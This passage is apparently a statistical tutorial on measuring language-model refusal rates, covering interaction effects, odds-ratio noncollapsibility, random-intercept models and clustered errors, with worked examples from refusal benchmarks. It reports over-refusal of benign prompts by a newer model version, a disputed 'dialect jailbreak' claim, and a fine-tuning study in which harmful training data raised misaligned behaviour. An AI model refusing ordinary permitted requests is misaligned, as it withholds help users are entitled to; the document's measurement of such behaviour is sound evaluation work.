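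Ai and Norton define an interaction effect as the amount by which the effect of one input changes when another input changes. The effects that matter to them are effects on the probability. In a logistic model, the probability is a curved function of all the inputs together, so the change in an effect depends on the whole function, not just on its product term.

For two continuous inputs x1 and x2, differentiating the probability with respect to each in turn gives

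b12·p(1 − p) + (b1 + b12·x2)(b2 + b12·x1)·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

The part before the plus sign comes from the product term. The rest comes from the bend of the curve and remains when b12 is zero. Its factor 1 − 2p is positive when the probability is below 50% and negative above that. For two yes/no inputs, such as version and prompt type, the difference of differences replaces this formula.

The size of the interaction therefore can't be read from b12, and the sign can't either. The table shows a model in which each input alone adds 1 to the log-odds. The interaction in percentage points changes with the starting rate (all figures computed):

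| Starting rate | Interaction if b12 = 0 | Interaction if b12 = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +2.6 points | +4.8 points |
| 26.9% | 0 | +5.5 points |
| 50% | −8.1 points | −5.3 points |

In the last row, the product term is positive but the interaction is negative. All three rows can occur in a single regression, because other inputs give different prompts different starting rates. Norton and colleagues wrote a program for the statistics package Stata that computes the interaction for each case in the data, and they warn that its sign often varies between cases.

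The significance test that software prints next to b12 tests whether b12 is zero, not whether the difference of differences is zero. In the invented example of cooking and medication, suppose each rate is based on 235 responses. The product term of −0.34 has a 95% interval from −1.49 to 0.80, so it is far from significant. The 12-point interaction has an interval from 2.5 to 21.5 points (computed), which excludes zero. An analyst who looked only at the product term would report that the release affected both kinds of question alike.

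Ai and Norton found 72 articles in economics journals from the 1980s and 1990s that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, and concluded that none had interpreted the coefficient correctly. Mize (2019), in *Best Practices for Estimating, Interpreting, and Presenting Nonlinear Interaction Effects*, examined 53 articles on such interactions that the *American Sociological Review* published after Ai and Norton's warning, between 2004 and 2016, and found that 50 relied only on the coefficient of the product term to decide whether the interaction was significant. In 2018 the journal's editors told contributors that "the case is closed" and that they should stop drawing conclusions about significance from this coefficient in logit and similar models.

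Mize says his advice assumes an interest in probabilities, and his count depends on that assumption. A sociologist asking about odds did nothing wrong by testing the product term. Mize also counted articles by the test they used, so we can't infer from his count how many of their conclusions a test on the probabilities would overturn. The editors' rule, as worded, is broader than the mathematics justifies, because the product term is a valid test of an interaction in log-odds.

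### Replies to Ai and Norton

In *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, the econometrician William Greene (2010) argues that tests of interactions in probability are not necessarily informative in the context of the model, and suggests ways to examine the effects without them. In his view, analysts should test coefficients when they decide what belongs in the model. Changes in probability then follow from the fitted model, so analysts should display them, for instance in a graph of predicted rates.

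The Opus data illustrate his concern. A statistical model with no product term already implies an interaction of −31.5 points, because Opus 4.6 refused borderline prompts much more often than benign ones. Rejecting the hypothesis of "no interaction in points" may therefore show little more than that the baselines differ, which is a good reason not to treat a significant result as a discovery about how the language model works. The interaction still matters to users, who experience the extra benign refusals whatever their mathematical origin.

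Buis (2010), in *Stata tip 87*, defends odds ratios as a legitimate way to state an interaction. He uses an American survey of working women to compare how much a college degree improves white and Black women's chances of a high-status job. The odds are 0.32 without a degree and 0.79 with one for white women, and 0.14 and 0.49 for Black women. The degree multiplies the odds by more for Black women (3.6 against 2.5) but adds more to the odds for white women (0.47 against 0.36). Buis regards both descriptions as accurate. The ratio takes the groups' different starting odds into account, and he says that whether to do so depends on the research question.

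The reversal in his example comes from subtracting odds, which few researchers do. On the more usual probability scale, the degree adds about 20 percentage points for white women and 21 for Black women (computed), so its effect is slightly larger for Black women, as it is with the odds ratio. The estimated product term was also not significant.

Ceilings and floors limit how far refusal rates can move, so an evaluator who wants to know whether safety training shifted a model's underlying tendency to refuse by the same amount on all prompts still has a reason to work in log-odds. Even a product term is affected by these limits. Much of the −1.03 for Opus probably comes from the 42 borderline prompts that were already at their ceiling.

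Buis had recommended keeping both tools, but Dow and colleagues quote two later publications that cite his defence as grounds for reporting odds ratios alone. They advise analysts to calculate both kinds of interaction routinely, unless they have a strong theoretical reason to prefer one.

A separate dispute concerns difference-in-differences studies, which estimate the effect of a policy by comparing a group that it affected with one that it didn't. Suppose a developer adds a filter for biology requests on the same day as several other changes. The refusal rate rises from 10% to 20% for chemistry requests, which the filter doesn't affect, and from 50% to 65% for biology requests. To find the effect of the filter, the evaluator has to estimate how often the system would have refused biology requests without it.

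If the other changes added the same number of points to both subjects, the biology rate would have reached 60% without the filter, and the filter added 5 points. If they instead multiplied the odds of refusal in both subjects by 2.25, the biology rate would have reached 69%, and the filter lowered refusals by about 4 points (computed). The product term in the logistic model is −0.19, which is negative like the second estimate.

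Puhani (2012) argues in *The treatment effect, the cross difference, and the interaction term* that the effect of the policy in such a model is the predicted rate with the product term minus the predicted rate without it. This single difference always has the same sign as the product term's coefficient. On this argument, the difference of differences that Ai and Norton recommend is the wrong quantity, because part of it would have appeared without the policy.

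Barkowski (2021), in *Interpretation of nonlinear difference-in-differences*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides, which make different assumptions about how the affected group would have changed without the policy. Analysts should use the difference of differences if they think the group would have changed by as many percentage points as the comparison group, and Puhani's single difference if they think its log-odds would have shifted by the same amount. Both assumptions can't be true unless the groups started from the same rate or the comparison group didn't change. Barkowski suggests checking earlier data to see whether the two groups had been moving in parallel in percentage points or in log-odds.

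An evaluator inside the company can do better by sending the biology requests through the system with the filter switched off. The dispute doesn't affect the comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7. Both versions responded to every benign and borderline prompt, so the evaluator can observe all four rates.

Uberti (2022), in *Interpreting logit models*, finds that interaction terms are typically easier to interpret than the recent literature implies. He argues that most researchers want to know how large an effect is for each group or at each level of some other input, and they can compute and plot those effects without calculating the interaction. In his example, a husband's income makes a married woman less likely to work, and the product term suggests that education weakens this effect. The plotted effects show that education weakens it for women without young children whose husbands earn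 little, but strengthens it for women with young children and wealthy husbands.

Radean, also writing in the Stata Journal, similarly prefers differences between predicted probabilities to derivatives, because they require less mathematics and describe a specific change in the input. Uberti's advice seems sound for refusal tests, since readers learn more from seeing that benign refusals rose by 43 points and borderline refusals by 5 than from seeing an interaction of −38.6.

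### Testing for an uneven effect

An evaluator who wants to claim that a change affected some prompts more than others can proceed as follows:

1. Name the scale before looking at the results, and give the reason for choosing it. Percentage points suit questions about what users will experience, while log-odds suit questions about an underlying tendency. An analyst who chooses afterwards can often find a scale that gives the preferred answer.
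2. Report the refusal rate and the number of responses in every cell, meaning every combination of version and kind of prompt. Readers who prefer another scale can then do their own arithmetic.
3. Estimate the contrast between the effects on the chosen scale, with an interval. In log-odds the contrast is the product term. In percentage points it is the difference of differences.
4. Check whether the other scale gives the same direction, and say so if it doesn't.

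For the contrast in percentage points, Mize recommends a test of second differences. The analyst divides the difference between the two effects by its standard error:

z = (effect A − effect B) / √(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B)

A z above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The covariance is zero if the two effects come from unrelated sets of responses, but not if the effects share prompts or come from the same fitted model. If the model includes other inputs, the effect for each kind of prompt can be an average marginal effect over the prompts of that kind.

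Comparing a change's effects on two kinds of prompt takes more data than measuring its overall effect. If an evaluator splits a test into two equal halves of similar variability, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect, so measuring the difference with the same precision takes about four times as many responses. Comparing many kinds of prompt can also produce false positives. The eight tasks in RefusalBench form 28 pairs, so one or two pairs would probably differ "significantly" by chance even if the release had affected all the tasks equally.

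Evaluators should avoid testing each kind of prompt separately and comparing which results are significant. Suppose refusals rise from 40% to 55% on one kind of prompt and from 40% to 49% on another, with 200 responses behind each rate. The 15-point rise is significant and the 9-point rise is not. The difference between the rises is 6 points, with an interval from about −8 to 20 (computed), so the data are compatible with equal effects and don't show that the change affected only the first kind. Using odds ratios would not change this conclusion, because both kinds of prompt have the same baseline.

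A table in Weidener and colleagues' paper could lead readers to make this mistake. In the column for Opus 4.7, bold type marks a significant difference from the previous version. The benign rate of 76.6% is bold and the borderline rate of 96.2% is not, so a reader might conclude that the release did not affect borderline prompts.

The borderline rate may not be in bold because its interval (92.9% to 98.0%) overlaps with the one for Opus 4.6 (87.2% to 94.4%). But two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. A direct calculation, again treating responses as independent, gives a rise of 4.7 points with an interval from 0.4 to 9.0. That interval is probably too narrow, since the rise seems to come from only five prompts, but there is no good evidence that borderline refusals stayed the same.

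The release affected benign prompts more in percentage points. The contrast is −38.6 points, with an interval from about −48 to −29. In log-odds, the interval for the product term runs from −1.93 to −0.12, which only just excludes zero. Because so much of the borderline evidence comes from five prompts, an evaluator should claim an uneven effect in percentage points but leave open whether the effect is uneven in log-odds.

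## Odds ratios for one prompt and for all prompts together

Suppose a new version multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor on every prompt, so that there is no interaction in log-odds. The odds ratio computed from the rates for all the prompts together will usually be smaller than that factor. Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. Two correct analyses of the same responses can therefore report very different odds ratios.

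### A smaller ratio without confounding

Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, illustrate the property with a small table of probabilities. Here are their numbers as refusal rates, with half of the prompts in each group:

| Prompts | Old version | New version | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 40% | +20 points | 2.00 | 2.67 |
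| Group B | 60% | 80% | +20 points | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| All prompts | 40% | 60% | +20 points | 1.50 | 2.25 |

The odds ratio is 2.67 in each group and 2.25 in the pooled data. Confounding can't explain the gap. According to Greenland and colleagues, a variable can confound a comparison only if it affects the outcome and is distributed differently between the two things compared. The kind of prompt affects refusals here, but both versions received the same half-and-half mix.

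The gap arises because pooling averages the probabilities, and odds don't rise in proportion to probabilities. The hidden-score picture also explains the gap, since a coefficient there is a shift relative to the spread of the random term. Within one group, that spread comes only from randomness in choosing words. In the pooled data, it also includes the difference between the groups, so the same shift gives a smaller coefficient.

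Percentage-point differences don't have this problem. If both versions receive the same prompts, the pooled difference is the average of the group differences, weighted by each group's share of the prompts. The pooled risk ratio is also a weighted average of the group ratios, but the weights are each group's share of the old version's refusals. Group B accounts for three quarters of those refusals, so its ratio of 1.33 gets a weight of three quarters, and the pooled ratio is 1.50 (computed).

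The odds ratio for a whole group is not always a weighted average of the odds ratios for its subgroups. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (2016) proves this with an imaginary drug trial in which the odds ratio is 3 for men and 3 for women. Any weighted average of 3 and 3 is 3, but the odds ratio for the whole trial is not 3.

Pooling groups with a common odds ratio moves it towards 1 but never past 1, as *Rothman diagrams* (2023), a paper on the geometry of these measures, points out. In a balanced test, noncollapsibility therefore can't make an increase in refusals look like a decrease. (Some statisticians call any noncollapsibility Simpson's paradox, while others keep that name for cases where the direction reverses.)

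The gap between the pooled and within-group odds ratios is often small. A later paper, also called *Rothman diagrams* (2025), explains that it is large only when the groups' baseline rates are far apart and the odds ratio within the groups is far from 1. In an example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), two groups of equal size have baseline rates of 18% and 62%, and the treatment adds 1 to the log-odds in each. In the pooled data, it adds 0.79.

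The gap between the odds ratio for each prompt and the pooled odds ratio can be much larger in refusal tests. In the earlier invented test, half the prompts had log-odds of −4 and the other half had log-odds of 4. Adding 2 to each prompt's log-odds gives every prompt an odds ratio of 7.4, but the pooled odds ratio is only 1.26 (computed).

### The two odds ratios for Opus 4.7

The logistic model of the benign and borderline Opus rates fits one odds ratio to both tiers, e^1.71, or 5.5. Averaged over the two tiers, its predicted rates rise from 62.4% to 86.4%, an odds ratio of 3.8. Adding the dual-use tier, where both versions always refused, lowers the pooled odds ratio further, to 3.3 (computed), even though each version's rates on benign and borderline prompts stay the same.

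The tiers are still mixtures of very different prompts, so the analysis can go one step further, to individual prompts. Weidener and colleagues numbered the five tries at each prompt and matched each try by Opus 4.6 with the same-numbered try by Opus 4.7. That gave 703 matched trials. In 112 of them only the newer version refused, and in one only the older version did. The other two counts below are approximate (computed from the published rates):

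| | Opus 4.7 refused | Opus 4.7 did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 refused | about 527 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 did not refuse | 112 | about 63 |

Weidener and colleagues used these counts for McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. The same counts also give an odds ratio. Suppose the old version refuses a certain prompt with probability p0 and the new one with probability p1, and the tries are independent. Then

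chance that only the new version refuses = p1(1 − p0)

chance that only the old version refuses = p0(1 − p1)

Dividing the first by the second gives p1(1 − p0) / [p0(1 − p1)], the odds ratio for that prompt. If every prompt has the same odds ratio, the expected totals over all prompts have this ratio too. The matched-pair estimate is therefore 112/1 = 112.

The pooled rates for the same trials, 75.0% and 90.9%, give an odds ratio of 3.3. Both calculations are correct, but they estimate different things:

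- The population-average odds ratio, 3.3, is about a request drawn at random from the whole test. The odds that Opus refuses it went from 3 to 1 up to about 10 to 1.
- The prompt-specific odds ratio, 112, is about repeated tries at one fixed prompt. It is the factor by which the release multiplied the odds of refusing that prompt, on the assumption that the factor is the same for every prompt.

In percentage points, counting the individual changes and subtracting the pooled rates give the same result, up to rounding. There were 112 changes towards refusal and one change back, so the net change is 111 out of 703, or 15.8 points.

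A reader can't apply the prompt-specific odds ratio to the overall baseline, which is an average over prompts with different baselines. An odds ratio of 112 applied to a rate of 75% predicts 99.7%, above the observed 90.9% (computed). The conversion formula works only for one prompt or for a group of prompts with the same baseline.

The matched-pair odds ratio of 112 also doesn't measure how many prompts the release affected, because it leaves out trials in which both versions did the same thing. If the test had included a thousand more prompts that both versions always refuse, the ratio would still be 112, but the overall refusal rate would have risen by only about 2 points (computed).

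The exact figure of 112 is unreliable because its denominator is a single trial that changed back. A second such trial would have halved the figure to 56, and with none it would have had no finite value. The assumption of a common factor is also doubtful, because the 112 changes came from only 23 prompts, with nearly all five tries changing on each. Of the other prompts, both versions refused roughly 105 and neither refused 13 (computed). The plainest description is that 23 of the 141 prompts went from almost never refused to almost always refused while the rest hardly changed, which no single odds ratio conveys.

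### A study of stated identity and dialect

Most published prompt-specific odds ratios come from regressions with random intercepts, which assume that the prompts' baseline log-odds follow a bell curve and estimate its variance. For example, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* puts 401 prompts to ChatGPT three times under each of four conditions and reports odds ratios from such regressions. Readers can't compare these odds ratios directly with the 21.03 in RefusalBench, which comes from a regression without prompt intercepts.

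*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports odds ratios with and without prompt intercepts for the same responses. Two openly available models completed sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In three conditions, the user introduced himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no profile and wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Singaporean English (Singlish) or standard English.

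One of the models, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused, so the refusal results concern only Google's Gemma-3-12B. An appendix gives the raw counts, with one response per prompt in each condition:

| Condition | Refusals out of 2,201 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black, stated | 637 | 28.9% |
| White, stated | 455 | 20.7% |
| Singaporean, stated | 414 | 18.8% |
| AAVE, no profile | 119 | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no profile | 100 | 4.5% |
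| Singlish, no profile | 18 | 0.8% |

Nearly 98% of these refusals were what Haq and Saldías call soft refusals, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were outright refusals.

With a stated profile, the refusal rate was 8.3 points higher for the Black user than for the white one. The risk ratio is 1.40 and the odds ratio from these counts is 1.56 (computed). The regressions give four other odds ratios for Black compared with white:

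| Regression | Without prompt intercepts | With prompt intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| No product terms | 1.52 | 4.19 |
| With product terms | 1.71 | 8.01 |

The rows differ because their odds ratios cover different prompts. Without product terms, the regression fits a single Black–white odds ratio across all topics, whether the user states his identity or the instruction signals it. With product terms, the Black–white coefficient applies only to the reference case, a prompt about gender from a user who states his identity.

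The columns differ mainly because of noncollapsibility. Every prompt appeared in every condition, so the intercepts can't be correcting for a difference in prompts between conditions. But the prompts varied widely in how readily Gemma refused them. In the regression behind the 8.01, the variance of the intercepts is 100.4, which is a standard deviation of about 10 in log-odds. Two prompts 10 log-odds apart could have refusal rates of 0.7% and 99.3% (computed).

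Haq and Saldías also report an average marginal effect of 7.5 percentage points for the stated Black profile, close to the raw gap of 8.3 points. Average predictions from a random-intercept model need not match the raw rates exactly. Applying the odds ratio of 4.19 to the white user's overall rate of 12.6% would instead give a predicted rate of 37.7% for the Black user. The actual rate, over stated profiles and dialect together, is 17.2% (computed).

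The paper's conclusion reports that stating a Black identity led to "a 400% increase in the odds of refusal". This probably comes from the odds ratio of 4.19, which is a 319% increase. In the pooled counts, the odds were 56% higher and the refusal rate 40% higher (computed). All of these figures show a bias against the Black profile, but 400% greatly exaggerates how many more refusals such a user would get.

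### Predictions for a typical prompt

According to Haq and Saldías's appendix, Gemma refused 119 of the 2,201 prompts with an AAVE instruction, and 116 of those refusals were soft. This contradicts their statement that switching from a stated profile to an implicit signal "dropped the refusal to zero percent".

The predictions behind this sentence most likely set the random intercept to zero. They would then describe a typical prompt, in the middle of the bell curve, rather than the average over all prompts. The published coefficients give such a prompt a refusal rate below 0.03% on every topic when the instruction is in AAVE (computed). The overall rate was 5.4% because a minority of prompts with intercepts far above zero raised it.

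The average marginal effects must reflect the spread of the prompts, even though the zero-percent prediction apparently doesn't. For Singlish compared with standard English without a profile, the paper reports a fall of 3.5 points, close to the raw gap of 3.7 points. Even in standard English, a typical prompt has a refusal rate below 0.03% (computed), so its rate couldn't fall by that much.

The choice matters just as much for another claim in the conclusion, that the odds of refusal were 99.88% lower for implicit prompts. Prompts with a stated profile led to 1,506 refusals. If the number of refusals had fallen by 99.88%, implicit prompts would have led to about 2, but they led to 237. The refusal rate fell by 84% and the pooled odds by 87% (computed).

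The raw rates also weaken the paper's claim of a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect gets requests past the model's safeguards. Gemma refused slightly more often in AAVE than in standard English without a profile. Most of the fall in refusals therefore came from leaving out the user's self-introduction, and only Singlish lowered them further.

To predict an overall refusal rate from a random-intercept model, an evaluator has to average the predictions over the distribution of intercepts. Setting the random intercept to zero repeats the mistake of using an average case. With prompts this varied, it can give a predicted rate close to zero when the overall rate is 5%.

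### Converting one odds ratio into the other

An approximate formula connects the two kinds of coefficient when the intercepts follow a bell curve:

population-average coefficient ≈ prompt-specific coefficient / √(1 + 0.346 × variance of the intercepts)

The constant 0.346 comes from replacing the logistic curve with a normal curve of nearly the same shape. The formula divides the coefficient by 1.16 when the variance is 1 and by 2.11 when the variance is 10 (computed).

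Simulations by Mood in a 2010 article, *Logistic Regression*, allow a check. She generated data in which the true coefficient of one input was 1, and then left a second, unrelated input out of the regression. Her own formula has the same form but uses 0.304, which is 1 divided by the variance of the standard logistic distribution. The first column gives the variance that the omitted input contributed to the log-odds:

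| Variance left out | Average estimate in the simulations | Formula with 0.346 (computed) | Mood's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Both formulas understate the shrinkage, but with 0.346 the error is at most 0.04. In RefusalBench, a model with random intercepts estimated the variance between prompts as 0.85. At that variance, the formula with 0.346 divides coefficients by 1.14, so the published odds ratio of 21.03 would correspond to roughly 32 for a given prompt (computed). The variance is much smaller than in the dialect study, probably because each prompt had a single intercept for all 18 language models, which often refused different prompts.

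For the dialect study, the formula converts the odds ratios of 4.19 and 8.01 to 1.31 and 1.42. The regressions without prompt intercepts gave 1.52 and 1.71, so this time the formula shrinks the coefficients too much (computed). One reason is that it works best for overall rates near 50%. In the reference case for the 8.01, the regression without prompt intercepts implies a baseline of only about 8%. At that rate, an exact calculation with bell-shaped intercepts gives about 1.5 instead of 1.42 (computed).

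The rest of the gap may come from assuming a bell curve. For about 1,480 of the prompts, Gemma refused either in all six conditions or in none. It refused only 18 prompts in the Singlish condition, so at most 18 were refused in all six, and nearly all of the 1,480 were never refused. We can't tell from six responses without a refusal whether a prompt's log-odds are −8 or −20. The estimated variance, and therefore the odds ratio of 8.01, depends heavily on the assumed bell curve, which the data can hardly test.

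The formula is least accurate when the prompts form two clusters. In the invented test with log-odds of −4 and 4, the variance is 16 and the prompt-specific odds ratio is 7.4. The formula gives a pooled odds ratio of 2.2, but the correct figure is 1.26 (computed). Many refusal tests have similar clusters. An evaluator who has the raw responses should compute the pooled rates directly and use the formula only for papers that don't publish them.

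### Comparing coefficients between regressions

The same property complicates the common practice of looking for explanations by adding an input to a regression and attributing any change in the first input's coefficient to the new input. Adding an input that is unrelated to the first leaves the expected coefficient unchanged in a linear regression, but the coefficient usually grows in a logistic regression.

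Mood shows this with artificial data on IQ, sex and university entrance. Girls are much more likely to enter university, but sex and IQ are unrelated, so sex does not confound the effect of IQ. Adding sex to the regression still raises the coefficient for IQ from 0.80 to 0.99, and the odds ratio from 2.24 to 2.69. The coefficient rises because sex explains some of the variation in the outcome, and the logistic model measures every coefficient relative to the variation that remains.

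In the dialect study, the odds ratio for Black compared with white users is 1.44 in the pooled counts (computed), 1.52 after adjusting for topic and for how the user signalled his identity, and 4.19 after adding prompt intercepts. The prompts were the same for all users, and the gap in percentage points hardly depends on the adjustment, so the rise to 4.19 doesn't show that most of the bias was hidden until the researchers controlled for the prompts.

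Karlson, Holm and Breen (2012) offered a remedy in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Same-sample Nested Models Using Logit and Probit*. Their method works in three steps:

1. Regress the added input on the input of interest and keep the residual, the part that the input of interest doesn't predict.
2. Fit one logistic regression with the input of interest and this residual, and another with the input of interest and the added input itself.
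3. Compare the coefficient of the input of interest in the two regressions.

Both regressions leave the same amount of variation unexplained, so a difference between the coefficients reflects confounding, not a change of scale. In Mood's example, IQ doesn't predict sex, so the residual is sex with its mean subtracted. The coefficient is 0.99 in both regressions, so the method correctly indicates no confounding.

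This remedy applies to two regressions on the same responses, but comparing separate groups is harder. Allison (1999) warned in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* that coefficients can differ between groups merely because the groups differ in unmeasured variation. Mood extends the warning to comparisons between samples and over time, which would include comparing successive releases of a language model.

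Suppose two language models each refuse half of all requests, and a strict system prompt adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal for every request in both models. Without the system prompt, the first model has a 50% chance of refusing each request, while the second has log-odds of −3 for half of the requests and 3 for the other half. Separate logistic regressions of refusal on the system prompt give a coefficient of 1.00 for the first model and 0.20 for the second. The refusal rates rise by 23 points and 5 points, respectively (computed).

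Judging by the coefficients, the system prompt seems to have five times as large an effect in the first model, although it shifted the log-odds of refusal for each request by the same amount in both. But the prompt does add more refusals for users of the first model. The comparison is therefore misleading if the analyst is asking about the underlying tendency to refuse, but not if the question is how many refusals the prompt adds.

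Kuha and Mills (2020) defend comparisons between groups on these grounds in *On Group Comparisons With Logistic Regression Models*. They argue that differences in the scale of a hidden score matter only if the researcher wants to study that score. If the researcher is interested in the yes/no outcome itself, it is legitimate to compare correct estimates for each group, even if the associations differ partly because the groups' other circumstances differ. Buis disputed Mood's article in a 2015 talk titled *Logistic regression: Why we often can do what we think we can do*.

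The defence is persuasive for most reports on refusals, but a larger coefficient alone doesn't show that one model has a stronger underlying reaction than another. Mood herself accepts some uses of the coefficients, because unmeasured variation that is unrelated to an input can't change the sign of its coefficient or the ranking of inputs within a single regression. By 2017, Mood had reported a widespread change in how researchers present logistic results.

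Evaluators of language models can also estimate the probability of an outcome for a single case, which sociologists usually can't do. A person either enters university or doesn't, so nobody can observe that person's probability of entering. An evaluator can send the same prompt fifty times to each version of a model and estimate both refusal rates for that prompt. Much of the variation that sociologists have to treat as unmeasured can then be measured, and the evaluator can show how much the refusal rate changed for each prompt before choosing a ratio to summarise the changes.

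## Uncertainty from repeated samples, shared prompts and zero counts

An evaluator who sends one prompt to a model fifty times learns a lot about how the model responds to that prompt but very little about how it responds to others. RefusalBench contains about 700 responses from each Opus version, but to only 141 prompts. The uncertainty in its refusal rates depends on what the evaluator wants them to describe. Statisticians call this the estimand, the exact quantity an analysis should estimate, including the population it refers to.

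### These prompts or prompts like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two quantities that evaluators often merge into one score. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. A refusal rate can likewise describe a model's behavior on the prompts tested or on all the prompts that the same procedure could have produced.

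With n prompts and K tries at each, the variance of the overall refusal rate is

variance = (variation between prompts + variation between tries / K) / n

The variation between prompts is the variance of their individual refusal rates, p, and the variation between tries is the average of p(1 − p) over the prompts. Miller (2024) derives this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection. If a claim covers only the prompts on the list, the variation between prompts drops out of the formula, because a repeat of the test would use the same prompts.

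Weidener and colleagues give a 95% interval of 70.8% to 81.6% for Opus 4.7's benign refusal rate of 76.6%, which treats all 235 responses as independent. But the rate would be the same if the model refused 36 of the 47 benign prompts every time and never refused the other 11. In that case, the published interval is too wide for those 47 prompts, because a second run would produce almost the same rate. It is also too narrow for similar prompts, because the evidence amounts to only 47 observations, which give an interval of 62.8% to 86.4% (computed).

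Keller and colleagues compared methods of estimating uncertainty on 22 language models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. NIST's *New Report* summarizes the work. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. Its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy, though more tries per question can narrow them. Mixed models (regressions with random intercepts) gave similar estimates with still narrower intervals. Some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

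Mixed models are more precise because they assume more, usually including that log-odds follow a bell curve. That assumption could hardly be tested with the refusals in the dialect study, so the gain in precision that NIST found on knowledge tests may not carry over to refusal tests.

A more dependable benefit of a mixed model is that it separates variation between prompts from variation between repeated samples of the same prompt. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which models scored about 83%, but the models answered each question fairly consistently in one set and less consistently in the other. A refusal rate of 83% could come from a model that refuses every prompt five times in six, or from one that always refuses five prompts in six and never refuses the sixth. Trying the same prompt again after a refusal can help only with the first model.

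### One model or a way of training models

The estimand also specifies which models the result covers. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model once on old data and once on new data, and the harmful-completion rate is 5 points lower with the new data. Thousands of test responses might narrow the interval around that difference to 2 points either side, but the interval applies only to those two models. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so repeating it with the same data produces a slightly different model. If the harmful-completion rate had a standard deviation of 4 points across such repeats, two runs on identical data would differ by 5 points or more about 38% of the time (computed).

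A claim about the training method needs several training runs per method, with the run as the unit of analysis, because more test responses don't reduce the uncertainty from differences between training runs. Five runs per method would reduce the standard error of the difference from 5.7 points to 2.5 (computed).

Weidener and colleagues describe the rise in benign refusals at Opus 4.7 as consistent with a known side effect of training on human feedback, which can make models too cautious in ambiguous cases. Their data are strong evidence of how Opus 4.7 behaves but weak evidence about the effects of that kind of training, because Opus 4.7 is a single model and outsiders don't know what else changed between versions.

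Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. In one model, Llama 3.1 8B, misaligned behaviour grew as that share grew. This design offers some protection against mistaking random differences between training runs for an effect of the harmful advice. Such differences could produce one bad model, but they would be unlikely to make misaligned behaviour increase steadily with the share of harmful advice.

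The other model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. The phrase "the refusal rate of this model" therefore doesn't fully define the quantity being estimated unless it includes the settings.

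### Repeated tries at one prompt

Responses that share a prompt, a model or a training run tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call clustering. The ordinary standard error of a rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), ignores this. A clustered standard error first adds up the deviations within each cluster:

standard error = (1/n) · √( Σ (sum of the deviations in a cluster)² )

Here n is the number of responses. Each response scores 1 if it is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and its deviation is that score minus the overall refusal rate.

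Suppose a model is given ten prompts five times each, and it always refuses six of them and never refuses the other four. The overall refusal rate is 60%, and the ordinary formula gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 points. To account for the shared prompts, we add up the deviations from 0.6 within each prompt before squaring. The sums are 5 × 0.4 = 2 for each refused prompt and 5 × (−0.6) = −3 for each answered one. Their squares total 6 × 4 + 4 × 9 = 60, so the standard error is √60/50, or 15.5 points. Trying each prompt only once would give the same standard error, so the four extra tries per prompt did not make the estimate more precise.

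Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on published tests. The clustered standard error was three times as large as the other on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. It was almost twice as large on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in several languages, and only a tenth larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

The right unit for clustering is the widest group of responses that share something relevant. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question and treated the question as the unit, because answers to paraphrases of the same question are correlated. For the overall rate in RefusalBench, the natural unit is the triple.

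The value of repeating each prompt depends on how much the responses to the same prompt vary. In Miller's example, the prompts' individual rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Going from one try per prompt to two cuts the variance of the estimated average by a third, and going to six cuts it by five ninths, but no number of tries can cut it by more than two thirds. For the Opus versions, repeating prompts has almost no benefit, and money for more responses would be better spent on more prompts. Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. With the same even spread, setting the temperature to zero makes every prompt's rate either 0% or 100%, which triples the variance between prompts.

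These methods are old, and software for them is easy to find. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons of evaluations, and states that every routine in it is decades old. Evaluators still often don't use these methods. Kaplan cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

### Pairing the two versions

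When both versions answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract one result from the other for each prompt and analyse the differences d:

standard error = √( Σ (d − mean of d)² / (n(n − 1)) )

In this formula n is the number of prompts. Pairing helps because two versions usually find the same prompts objectionable, and the subtraction removes that shared variation. By the majority-of-responses count, Opus 4.6 refused 15 of the 47 benign prompts, and Opus 4.7 refused those 15 and 21 more. The table shows three intervals for the rise (all computed):

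| Analysis | Rise in benign refusals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 235 responses per version, all independent | 43.3 points | 35 to 51 |
| 47 prompts, not paired | 44.7 points | 27 to 63 |
| 47 prompts, paired | 44.7 points | 30 to 59 |

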